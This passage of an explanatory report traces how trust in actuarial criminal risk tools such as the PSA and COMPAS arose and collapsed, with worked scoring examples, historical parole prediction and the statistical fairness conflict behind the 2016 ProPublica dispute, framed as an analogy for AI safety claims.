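# How trust in neutral algorithms collapsed, and what that suggests about AI safety claims

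## What is a risk assessment tool, and in what senses was it called neutral?

A risk assessment tool is a scoring formula that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss a court date. Between arrest and trial, an American judge deciding on release, bail or detention may see one score for missed hearings and another for new arrests. At sentencing, and when a parole board considers early release, the score covers only the risk of reoffending. The Appeal's explainer *Risk Assessment* reported that nearly every US state and the federal system had adopted some version of these tools.

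Most of these tools are actuarial, which means they use statistics from past cases rather than a professional's judgement of the individual. The approach goes back to Illinois parole decisions in the 1920s. People often call the tools artificial intelligence, which is a little misleading. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one machine-learning system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The others mostly just add up a few numbers. Two tools dominate the debate. COMPAS is a commercial tool with an unpublished formula, made by Northpointe (now Equivant). The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a pretrial tool with published weights, funded by the Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures).

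For decades officials and researchers argued that tools like these decide more objectively and fairly than people do, a view this report calls the neutrality narrative. It persists in *History of Risk Assessment*, where the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance credits actuarial tools with "structured, objective, and evidence-based criteria". Civil rights groups now say nearly the opposite. In *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warns that the tools only "seem objective or neutral" and wants courts to release most people without them. Between about 2016 and 2020 many experts and advocates moved from the first view towards the second.

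People now make similar arguments about frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Developers of these models make safety claims, which are public statements that a model's risks are acceptable or below a stated threshold, together with the evidence offered for them. Trust in those claims could collapse in the same way.

Much of the disagreement over risk scores came from people using "neutral" to mean different things. The differences are easiest to see by looking at an actual score.

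### How a score is made

Developers start with an outcome to predict and many past cases. *The Public Safety Assessment*, a test of the tool on Kentucky records by DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, describes how the PSA was developed. Its developers had a database of over 1.5 million cases from more than 300 jurisdictions, of which about 750,000 were usable. They tested hundreds of possible predictors and kept nine. Each factor had to fit earlier research, be available without interviewing the defendant, and, except for age, concern the current charge or the criminal record. The developers left out employment, schooling and housing to limit bias against poor people and communities of colour.

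Next come the weights. Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the developers, told Stanford Law School (2019) that the team took them from logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. The method yields an odds ratio for each factor: the number by which the odds of, say, a missed hearing multiply when the factor is present. The team rounded these ratios to make scoring easier. (Strictly, it is the logarithms of odds ratios that add up, so a sheet that adds rounded ratios is already a simplification.)

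Dana is an invented defendant, aged 31 and under arrest for shoplifting. She has one earlier misdemeanor conviction and another case pending, and she missed a hearing last spring. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), published by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that maintains the tool, gives the weights. For risk of missing court, Dana gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing, a total of 4 out of a possible 7. Two or more missed hearings in the past two years would have counted for 4 points instead of 2, and an older one would have added 1.

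A table then converts the total to a score from 1 to 6. Totals of 3 and 4 both become a 4, so Dana's score for failure to appear is 4. A separate sheet for new arrests uses seven factors and gives the pending charge much more weight, at 3 points. She gets 5 of 13 possible points on that sheet, which also converts to a 4. She does not get a "violence flag", the tool's third output.

DeMichele and colleagues studied 164,597 Kentucky cases from 2013 and 2014 in which the defendant was released before trial. Among those with a 4 for failure to appear, 19.8% missed court, so about four in five people with Dana's score appeared. The score ranks people only moderately well. In a random pair of cases, one with a missed hearing and one without, the case with the missed hearing has the higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability that goes with a given score also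 varies from place to place. In Kentucky, 32% of those with a 6, the top score, missed court. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports a rate above 51% for the same score in two New Mexico districts, though it counts only felony cases.

The last step is to attach a recommendation, which local officials choose rather than derive from statistics. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells them to draw up a grid with one score along each side and decide which level of supervision goes in each box, so the same scores can lead to different supervision in different places. Dana's two scores of 4 lead to one phone call and one meeting a month under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), but to "intensive supervision", with two calls and two meetings a month,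 under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*.

### What the records contain

These scores estimate the likelihood of events recorded in official files. The PSA counts a "failure to appear" when a person misses a hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. It counts a "new criminal arrest" even when the police only issue a citation or summons. Neither definition requires that the person meant to flee or committed a crime.

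The gap between missing a hearing and fleeing is probably wide. The Appeal points out that people miss court because they are homeless, cannot find childcare or forget. Reminders would do little to stop someone determined to flee, yet Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's guide says they improve appearance rates by about 30 to 50 percent. Where 85% of people already appear, as in Kentucky, the rate cannot rise that much, so the figure can only refer to a cut in missed hearings.

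Arrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, and the direction of the error can vary by offence. For drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for, there is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. Many researchers therefore preferred to test the tools on violent crime, where officers have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) checked that assumption against police reports of violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Within a state, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders. For robbery and assault they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police forces in places with more Black offenders made arrests in fewer cases. The paper suggests that those forces put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents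 who distrusted them cooperated less. So a tool trained on arrests may overstate one group's offending for some crimes and understate it for others, and the arrest data alone cannot show which.

### Five meanings of "neutral"

Someone who called a risk score neutral could have meant any of the following:

- The same rule applies to everyone.
- Race is not an input.
- The score is equally accurate for different groups.
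- The score is free of its maker's interests.
- The thresholds contain no value judgement.

Dana's case satisfies the same-rule test. Anyone with her age and record gets the same two 4s, regardless of the judge or the judge's mood. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits working out the scores by hand, to avoid human error. Race is not an input, so nothing on the scoresheet changes if Dana is Black or white. Anyone can confirm both points by reading a few pages, which may be part of why the tool's defenders relied on them.

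But *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) cautions that dropping race and ethnicity from a formula may not remove bias, since the remaining inputs can carry it. Suppose Dana's pending charge is for drug possession and came from a street stop in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood. Another woman with the same habits and otherwise the same record lives in a less patrolled one and was not stopped. Without the pending charge, her new-arrest score is 2 instead of 4, and New Orleans would recommend "administrative" supervision for her instead of "intensive". The same rule was applied to both women, but their records differed because their neighbourhoods were policed differently.

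Establishing equal accuracy requires both data and a decision about what "accurate" means. DeMichele and colleagues report how many Black and white defendants missed court at each score, and at what rate, so we can calculate the size of each group. For illustration only, the table below treats scores of 4 to 6 as "high risk". The counts of people who appeared are approximate.

| Kentucky cases, released defendants | Black | White |
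|---|---|---|
| High risk, missed court | 2,617 | 9,923 |
| High risk, appeared | 8,550 | 32,500 |
| Lower risk, missed court | 2,095 | 9,199 |
| Lower risk, appeared | 14,400 | 81,900 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has a given outcome. Here, 17.0% of Black defendants and 14.3% of white defendants missed court.

Predictive parity holds when a high-risk label is right equally often in each group. It holds in this table, where about 23% of the high-risk cases in each group ended in a missed hearing.

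The false positive rate is the share of people with a high-risk label among those who did not do the thing being predicted. Among defendants who came to court, that share was about 37% for Black defendants and 28% for white ones.

The same counts support both the claim that the label means the same thing for everybody and the claim that Black defendants who did nothing wrong were more likely to get it. Both claims are arithmetically correct. As Fogliato and colleagues note, later work showed that a tool cannot equalise both measures when base rates differ, and this conflict was central to the 2016 dispute over COMPAS.

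Even predictive parity fails at the lower scores on the Kentucky scale. At a score of 1, the rate of missed hearings was 11.4% for Black defendants and 6.7% for white defendants, so the lowest score understated the risk for Black defendants. The gap reversed on the new-arrest scale, where police rearrested 8.9% of Black defendants and 11.4% of white defendants with a score of 3. *Public safety assessment*, the journal version, says in its abstract that the missed-court scores work differently by race but that the differences "do not lead to disparate impact". That reading is defensible for someone who cares mainly about what a high score means, but less reassuring to someone who counts false positives. Many courts cannot make this comparison. New Mexico had the PSA in 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025, but Severson and colleagues could not test it for racial differences because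 race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of their sample.

Neither tool came from a disinterested maker. Northpointe sold COMPAS for profit. The Arnold Foundation supported the PSA to reduce the burden of the early stages of criminal justice on vulnerable people, which is a reasonable policy goal but still an interest. The foundation also kept the formula under nondisclosure agreements at first. It supplied the data for the Kentucky test, and the developers had already coded each person's risk factors in that data. It also funded the published study, as DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020) disclose in *Public safety assessment*. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and the researchers did report racial differences that their funder is unlikely to have hoped for. But a court that wanted evidence wholly independent of the tool's maker would not have found it in this study.

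The remaining choice is where to set the thresholds. With the cutoff at 4, the high-risk label in the table covers 12,540 cases in which the defendant missed court, a little over half of all such cases, and about 41,000 in which the defendant appeared. Raising the cutoff to 5 would remove the label from more than half of those 41,000, but it would also reduce the number of missed-court cases covered to 6,696. Nobody could work out from Kentucky's records, however many there were, how much needless supervision or how many nights in jail a missed hearing is worth. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call choosing a threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

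The highest scores have the most serious consequences. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's guide leaves detention out of the grid, on the grounds that the law decides who is eligible for it. New Orleans sends people in its highest risk level to a detention hearing. In New Jersey, a 6 on either scale leads to a preliminary recommendation of "No Release Recommended". About two in three Kentucky defendants who were released with a score of 6 for failure to appear came to court.

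## Why did reformers and researchers trust the tools, and who objected early?

The PSA's method of adding up a few points and reading a rate off a table is about a century old, and so is the argument over whether it works. In 1923 Sam Warner, a professor at the University of Oregon, compared men who had kept the terms of their parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory with men who had broken them. He concluded that the parole board would gain nothing by considering the sixty-odd facts in its files. Hornell Hart, a little-known child-welfare researcher in Iowa, replied the same year that Warner had skipped the statistical tests, and that scientific use of the same data could halve violations. Hart wanted each prisoner to have a "prognostic score". *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) dates the birth of risk assessment to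 Hart's reply.

### Burgess's point count

Illinois was the first state to act on the idea, largely because its parole system was in disgrace. In 1926 escaping prisoners killed a deputy warden, and police who searched the office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission that included Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Even a mediocre score could have improved on the process the commission found, which Harcourt (2003) describes in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*. The parole board spent two or three minutes with a prisoner. Some files were so jumbled that a researcher needed a day or more to put one in order, and many showed signs that a hired lawyer or a politician had worked on the case.

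Burgess sorted the records of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three prisons, by 21 factors. Some are still familiar, such as offence, age, work record and criminal record. Others were the nationality of a man's father, his "mental age" and his "social type", for which the options included hobo, gangster, farm boy and ne'er-do-well. For each factor, Burgess worked out which categories had a lower parole violation rate than the men as a whole. A man got one point for each of these categories he belonged to. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the table for the 1,000 men from Joliet.

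| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Only 93 of the 1,000 men were in the top and bottom rows of the table, where the results are most striking. The largest group, with 7 to 9 points, violated parole 44% of the time, which is close to even odds. If a parole board guessed that every man would succeed, it would be wrong about 285 times. If it used the table and guessed failure for everyone with 6 points or fewer, it would be wrong about 243 times. That is 15% fewer errors, and it probably overstates the table's accuracy, because Burgess derived the points from these same men. Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan later made this kind of calculation for 22 published tables, and Schuessler reports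 that the average reduction in errors was 16%.

Some of the categories also predicted different results at different prisons. At Joliet, 70.5% of hobos violated parole, against 28.4% of all paroled men. At Pontiac, the state reformatory, the figures were 14.3% and 22.1%. If we apply Burgess's rule to each prison separately, a hobo gets a point at Pontiac but not at Joliet.

At Harvard, Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck were building a similar table from just under 500 men who had left the Massachusetts Reformatory. They used six factors, covering the offence, criminal record, work habits and mental abnormality, and gave more weight to the ones that best separated successes from failures. They left out race. The weighting mattered little. When George Vold scored 1,192 Minnesota cases with and without weights, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92.

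The Gluecks differed more in what they wanted to do with their predictions. They reported that 80% of the men had failed on parole, counting some behaviour that was not criminal, and concluded that many offenders would never reform. They proposed that a "treatment tribunal" of psychiatrists and other medical experts should replace judges in sentencing and be able to hold dangerous people for life. In 1952 they took out a full-page newspaper advertisement announcing that future murderers could be spotted in kindergarten.

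### The case Burgess made to the public

Burgess was more cautious. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936), he admitted that the average man was hostile to parole, and accepted that newspapers were partly to blame because they reported the failures and never the successes. The only way he knew to answer the dramatic case was "the appeal to statistics". He rejected both severity and leniency because he thought neither protected the public, and he told parole boards not to use the scores "too mechanically". Much of the later case for the tools' neutrality already appears in this paper, including the promise to be neither harsh nor soft and the assurance that a person still makes the decision.

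Burgess's evidence that prediction worked was weaker than he thought. At one institution, parole violations were 40% below the number the table predicted, and still 18.8% below it after he allowed for the board's preference for safer men. Burgess took this as evidence for both prediction and better supervision. But if men with the same score now violated parole much less often, the rates in the table were wrong.

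Michael Hakeem checked an updated Illinois parole prediction table against 1,108 parolees from 1939 and 1940 and found that it consistently overstated the violation rate. Ohlin found the same with 8,013 parolees and proposed correcting the table every year using the newest parolees' first-year results. Barkev Sanders had already reported a worse problem in the federal system in 1935, where a table based on one year's parolees barely separated violators from non-violators among people released in the next six months.

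Enthusiasm for the tools also far exceeded their use. In a journal editorial, Gault (1933) announced that New Jersey had adopted prediction and that an informal version in Minnesota had an error of only 2%. The 2% was probably the difference between the predicted and actual rates for a whole group, since no table of the time sorted individuals nearly so well. Stevenson and Cox found no evidence that anyone in New Jersey ever used the tool that the state's director of prison statistics had published in 1928. According to Schuessler, Illinois was still the only state with a working system in the mid-1950s.

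The approach spread in the 1970s, after most of the odd categories had gone. The US Parole Commission's Salient Factor Score used Burgess's simple count because staff could work it out easily, but it had only seven factors, mostly about the person's criminal record. Harcourt describes this narrowing as the main trend of the century. It must have helped the tools look neutral, since a previous conviction is a matter of record, unlike being a ne'er-do-well. But the change was uneven. California's first parole score counted race as one of its four factors.

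### The eugenic background

The categories that disappeared came from eugenic criminology, according to Stevenson and Cox. This theory held that most crime comes from a class of people who are defective from birth. If that were true, a prison system would need a way, such as a score, to separate "normal" offenders, who could go home, from born criminals, who should stay locked up and have no children.

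The evidence for this is stronger for some founders than for others. The Gluecks advocated sterilising some delinquent women. Hart wrote that the children of criminals and the "weak-minded" poisoned the race. Clark Tibbitts, who extended Burgess's method, built a tool that gave prisoners a "black mark" for being Black. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and a textbook he co-wrote praised a leading eugenicist, but most of his work was about neighbourhoods and social conditions. Stevenson and Cox acknowledge that his writing generally did not endorse biological theories of crime.

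Their best evidence about Burgess is probably the tool itself. Almost all its information dated from around the time of sentencing, and only a man's punishment record in prison could show whether he had changed since. The tool therefore measured reform poorly and fit better with the idea that criminals come in fixed types. But Burgess may simply have used what was in the files.

Stevenson and Cox reject the "genetic fallacy" of condemning a practice because of where it came from. They point out that courts could use scores to offer people support, and that a judge who guesses at risk without any tool may be following the same eugenic logic. They worry that people will read "high risk" as a fact about someone's character when it may describe their situation. A starving person left alone with someone else's sandwich is at high risk of stealing it, and the sensible response is to feed them.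 Dana's score has the same problem, because it doesn't account for why she missed her hearing.

### Formulas against professionals

The scientific case for the tools came mostly from psychology and did not depend on any theory of crime. It compared actuarial methods with clinical prediction, the psychologists' term for an experienced professional's judgement. The psychologist Paul Meehl set out this contrast in a 1954 book and collected about twenty studies, including Burgess's parole study, that had used both methods to predict the same outcomes. In nearly all of them, the actuarial method did at least as well as the professionals.

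The pattern held as studies accumulated. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported it again in 1989 for nearly a hundred comparisons. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average than professionals. In many of the studies the two were roughly equal, and professionals were clearly better in only a few. One likely reason is that professionals are less consistent, especially when tired or hurried. They also seldom find out how their predictions turned out.

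By the 2010s, the official view in American criminal justice favoured actuarial tools over unaided professional judgement. The Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments in Correctional Settings* (2013) described unstructured professional assessments as "not particularly accurate" and the first actuarial tools as a "drastic advance". The Bureau of Justice Assistance cites human error and bias, both conscious and unconscious, as the reason for moving away from professional judgement.

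But a formula can beat a professional and still predict badly. In something close to a direct test, Ferris Laune, Illinois's first prison actuary, asked several inmates in 1934 to guess how 150 fellow prisoners would do on parole. By 1950 researchers could check the guesses against what had happened to 110 of the prisoners. The inmates did slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither did much better than applying the overall rate to everyone. The inmates were not clinicians, though they may well have known the men better than a parole board did.

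The psychological research also measured only accuracy. It could show that a formula forecasts arrests better than a judge does, but not whether such a forecast is a good reason to keep someone in prison. *Punishing Risk* (Collins, 2018) points out that some of the tools' creators explicitly warned that they had not designed them for deciding whether to imprison someone or for how long. The American Law Institute, an influential body that drafts model laws, recommended using the tools at sentencing anyway.

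### "Smart on crime"

Politics, rather than better accuracy, explains why politicians became interested in the tools when they did. From the late 1960s both main parties competed to be "tough on crime", and the cost of prisons and jails rose sharply. By the 2000s many politicians wanted to lock up fewer people without looking lenient. *The liberal dream of smart detention?* (Wenzelburger and König, 2022) describes how the slogan "smart on crime", with risk assessment at its centre, solved this problem. Governors who would have been open to attack for simply releasing more defendants could instead adopt a tool and say that it identified the low-risk people who did not need to be in jail and kept the dangerous ones inside.

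Risk assessment tools appealed to people who agreed on little else. Fiscal conservatives wanted to save money, some evangelical Christians had moral objections to mass imprisonment, and liberals cared about civil rights and rehabilitation. In 2011 the American Civil Liberties Union recommended the tools to reduce racially biased decisions, a position it later abandoned.

To find out what led states to use the tools, Wenzelburger and König recorded whether each of the 50 states had a statewide pretrial tool in each year from 2000 to 2020 (1,050 state-years). They used logistic regression to relate tool use to the state's finances, neighbours, crime rate and party in power. States were more likely to have a tool if they spent more on police and prisons, had more public debt, imprisoned more people or had neighbours that already used one. They were less likely to have one if violent crime was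 high, presumably because releasing people is harder to defend then. The study found no consistent effect of electing judges, although elected judges might welcome a score they could blame when a release went wrong.

Party also mattered, although "smart on crime" is usually described as a bipartisan cause. Democrats held the governorship in about 63% of the state-years with a tool and 42% of those without. A Democratic governor made a clear difference only when Democrats also controlled the legislature. The paper's coefficients imply that full Democratic control roughly doubled the odds of having a tool, compared with a Republican governor and a legislature that Democrats did not fully control. Budgets and neighbouring states had larger effects than party.

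These results are suggestive, but the 1,050 state-years represent fewer separate decisions. The study counts each year a tool was in use, so Virginia, which introduced its tool in 2003, contributes 18 years from what was mostly a single decision. The model adjusts for time, but this doesn't add independent cases. The study also leaves out counties, some of which had tools long before their states did. And a link between prison spending and adoption is consistent with the cost-saving explanation but doesn't show that legislators wanted to save money.

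The political case had the same weakness Burgess worried about in 1936. Most people released on a low score would never make the news, but one who committed a terrible crime would, and opponents could then blame whoever had introduced the tool. A tool that sorts people by probability will produce some such cases even when it works as intended.

### The objections before 2016

The main arguments against the tools were in print while states were still adopting them. One of them is about liberty. In 1987, in *United States v. Salerno*, the Supreme Court upheld detention before trial for people whom a court considers dangerous. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the Constitution does not allow the government to jail an innocent person to prevent a future crime. He objected to detaining people on a prediction at all, so a more accurate score would not answer him.

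Bernard Harcourt, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, objected to what prediction does to the groups it singles out. In 2003 he asked whether more refined actuarial methods had themselves made American prisons more racially unequal. In his 2007 book *Against Prediction*, he argued that they could, through what he called a ratchet effect.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and one commits 60% of the offences. The police give that group 60% of their attention, and the chance that an offence leads to an arrest rises in proportion to attention. The group will then account for 69% of arrests. If the police now divide their attention according to the arrest figures, the group's share of arrests rises to 77%, although neither group's offending has changed. Any score that counts past arrests or convictions will reflect this exaggeration.

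Harcourt also argued that targeting high-risk groups could increase crime overall. People in the targeted group may have few alternatives and hardly respond to the extra policing, while everyone else may commit more crime once they notice that the police are looking elsewhere. Both arguments depend on how people respond to enforcement, which is difficult to measure, so they identify a danger without showing how large it is. Defenders of the tools could reasonably reply that judges look at criminal records too, so removing the score would not remove the ratchet.

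In 2014 the law professor Sonja Starr criticised the use of risk scores at sentencing, where some tools counted a defendant's sex, employment, education and family circumstances. She argued that this punished people more harshly for being male or poor, which the constitutional guarantee of equal protection should rule out, and that a group average is a weak basis for a claim about one person in the group. She also argued that a judge choosing between two and five years needs to know how much the extra three would change the defendant's chance of reoffending, which a risk score does not estimate.

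Eric Holder, the US Attorney General, raised a similar concern that August in a speech to defence lawyers. He warned that basing sentences on education, economic background or neighbourhood could worsen existing disparities. He still supported using prediction to steer prisoners into programmes that might lower their risk.

A developer could meet part of Starr's and Holder's criticism by deleting the factors they objected to, as the PSA's developers did. Harcourt's criticism is much harder to meet that way, because a tool without those factors relies even more on the criminal record, which the ratchet operates through.

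States kept adopting the tools despite these objections. According to Wenzelburger and König, Rhode Island was among the states that introduced a statewide tool in 2018, eleven years after Harcourt's book and four years after Holder's speech.

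## What did the 2016 dispute over COMPAS establish?

Harcourt, Starr and Holder had warned that risk scores could deepen inequality, but they had few figures on the tools courts were using because hardly anyone had collected them. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American tools in 2013 and found that most had only one or two validation studies, often by the people who had built the tool. Desmarais found no substantial body of US research on whether the scores were racially biased. Holder asked the US Sentencing Commission to study the question, but it did not. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, did its own study and published the results in May 2016 as *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016).

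The article opens with two arrests. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped both when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. The comparison proves little, because any tool that is wrong about a third of the time, as COMPAS was in Broward County, will produce pairs like this. The better evidence was in the data, which ProPublica published.

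### How ProPublica tested the scores

ProPublica describes its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It chose Broward County, Florida, because the county was large, used COMPAS in decisions about release before trial, and was subject to strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, and the reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial. COMPAS rates each person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores are based on 137 questions that do not include race.

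To find out what these people did next, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 matches and found errors in 3.75%. To identify the arrest that had led to each score, they looked for a case within 30 days of the assessment and dropped the person if they found none.

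A person counted as reoffending if police booked them into jail for a new offence within two years, the period in Northpointe's guide. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not count. The reporters meant to leave out anyone they could not follow for two years, but they made a mistake in doing so that nobody noticed until 2019. They ended up with 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

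Finally, they combined the medium and high labels into one "higher risk" group. According to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in people with either label than in those labeled low.

| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |

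Among the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a higher-risk label, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk label, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. COMPAS's errors tended to overstate the risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants.

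Two other figures in the article were weaker. One came from a logistic regression, in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history, current charge and later record. The article overstated this result by saying it "isolated the effect of race". The model sorted age into only three bands and left out schooling and employment, although Northpointe, which kept its calculation secret, had told the reporters that both were in its formula. Some of the 45% may come from those factors, and whether it is fair to count them is a separate question.

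The other figure was that only 20% of the people "predicted to commit violent crimes" went on to do so. That figure counts everyone with a medium or high violence score as predicted to commit a violent crime. About 11% of all defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so people with the label had nearly twice the average risk, though four in five of them had no such arrest.

### Northpointe's reply

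Northpointe answered that summer with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone. In ProPublica's own data, police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants labeled higher risk and 59% of the white defendants with that label. That is close to predictive parity, though the label was right slightly more often for Black defendants. ProPublica quotes the company as calling the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ.

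Three criminal justice researchers reanalysed the data and sided with the company on this point. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, compared rearrest rates within each of Northpointe's three bands:

| COMPAS label | Black, rearrested | White, rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The difference is largest in the low band, where the label understated the risk for Black defendants. The scores also correctly ranked random pairs of defendants of the same race 70% of the time for Black defendants and 69% for white defendants.

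Neither side was entirely detached. Lowenkamp had helped develop the PSA, so he had some interest in the reputation of risk assessment. The Arnold Foundation, which paid for the PSA, also funded ProPublica, as the article disclosed. But both sides used the same public data, so readers could check the numbers themselves.

Flores and colleagues raised two other serious objections. The first was that Northpointe built these scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. That is true, but Broward County was giving the scores to judges in pretrial hearings, so the objection counts more against the county than against ProPublica.

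The second objection was that ProPublica should not have grouped the medium and high labels together. This matters less than it sounds. When Flores and colleagues counted only the "high" label, false positive rates fell sharply, to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. But the Black rate was then nearly three times the white rate, instead of about twice.

### Why both sides could be right

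Both sides counted the same 805 Black and 349 white defendants who had a higher-risk label and no new arrest, but they divided those counts by different totals.

Northpointe measured how often the higher-risk label was wrong. Among defendants who got the label, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not arrested again, so white defendants fared slightly worse. ProPublica measured how often people who were not arrested again had been given the label. The rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, so Black defendants fared much worse.

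ProPublica mixed up the two figures in its own reply, writing that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified. The correct figure for that group is 37%. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a related mistake by arguing that white defendants with higher scores are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, although ProPublica's own counts show the reverse. The argument relied on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a label changes a group's odds of reoffending, and the two groups started with different odds.

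The reply made a stronger argument about whose view of the score should count. A judge wants to know how much to trust a label, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of being mislabeled. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" and still biased from the defendant's.

In October, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) explained in the *Washington Post* why the two findings occurred together. Among defendants with a score of seven, 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended, but Black defendants reoffended at a higher rate overall. If a label carries the same risk in both groups, the group with the higher rate of reoffending must have a larger share of its members labeled higher-risk, and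 also a larger share of those who never reoffend. This is now the common reading of the dispute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the verdict "Both were right" on *Machine Bias* and Northpointe's reply, which it presents side by side.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the exact relationship, which takes only a few lines to derive.

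In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people are arrested again. If the false negative rate is FNR, pN × FNR of them are labeled low-risk, and the other pN × (1 − FNR) are correctly labeled high-risk.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high-risk labels that prove right, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong high-risk labels for every correct one. If PPV is 0.6, for example, there are two wrong labels for every three correct ones. The number of wrong high-risk labels is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

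The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who have no new arrest. N cancels, and we get:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds for any yes-or-no label in any group, provided the label is right at least once. It does not depend on any facts about crime, race or COMPAS.

In each of two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people, 60% of high-risk labels are correct and 40% of reoffenders get a low-risk label. The groups differ only in their base rate of reoffending.

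| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 400 |
| Rearrested, high-risk label | 300 | 240 |
| All high-risk labels | 500 | 400 |
| Not rearrested, high-risk label | 200 | 160 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 26.7% |

The second group has a lower false positive rate because it has fewer wrong high-risk labels, and these are divided by a larger number of people without a new arrest. The difference arises even though nobody designed the label to be harsher on the first group.

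In Broward County, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor in the equation, p/(1 − p), was 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. All else equal, this would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Most of the remainder comes from the false negative rates, because COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white reoffenders. The base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable but did not determine its exact size or form.

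A developer could equalise the false positive rates alone while keeping predictive parity, but only by labelling more of one group's reoffenders as low risk. In the example, the first group's false negative rate would have to rise from 40% to 60%. Chouldechova estimates that in Broward the false negative rate for Black defendants would have had to rise from 28% to about 70%, which she considers a substantial loss of accuracy.

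### The result of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's equation covers a label with a single cutoff. One might hope that a full scale of probabilities would escape the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups. Of the people with a score of 30%, say, 30% reoffend, and this is true in each group separately.
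- Balance for the negative class. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class. People who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

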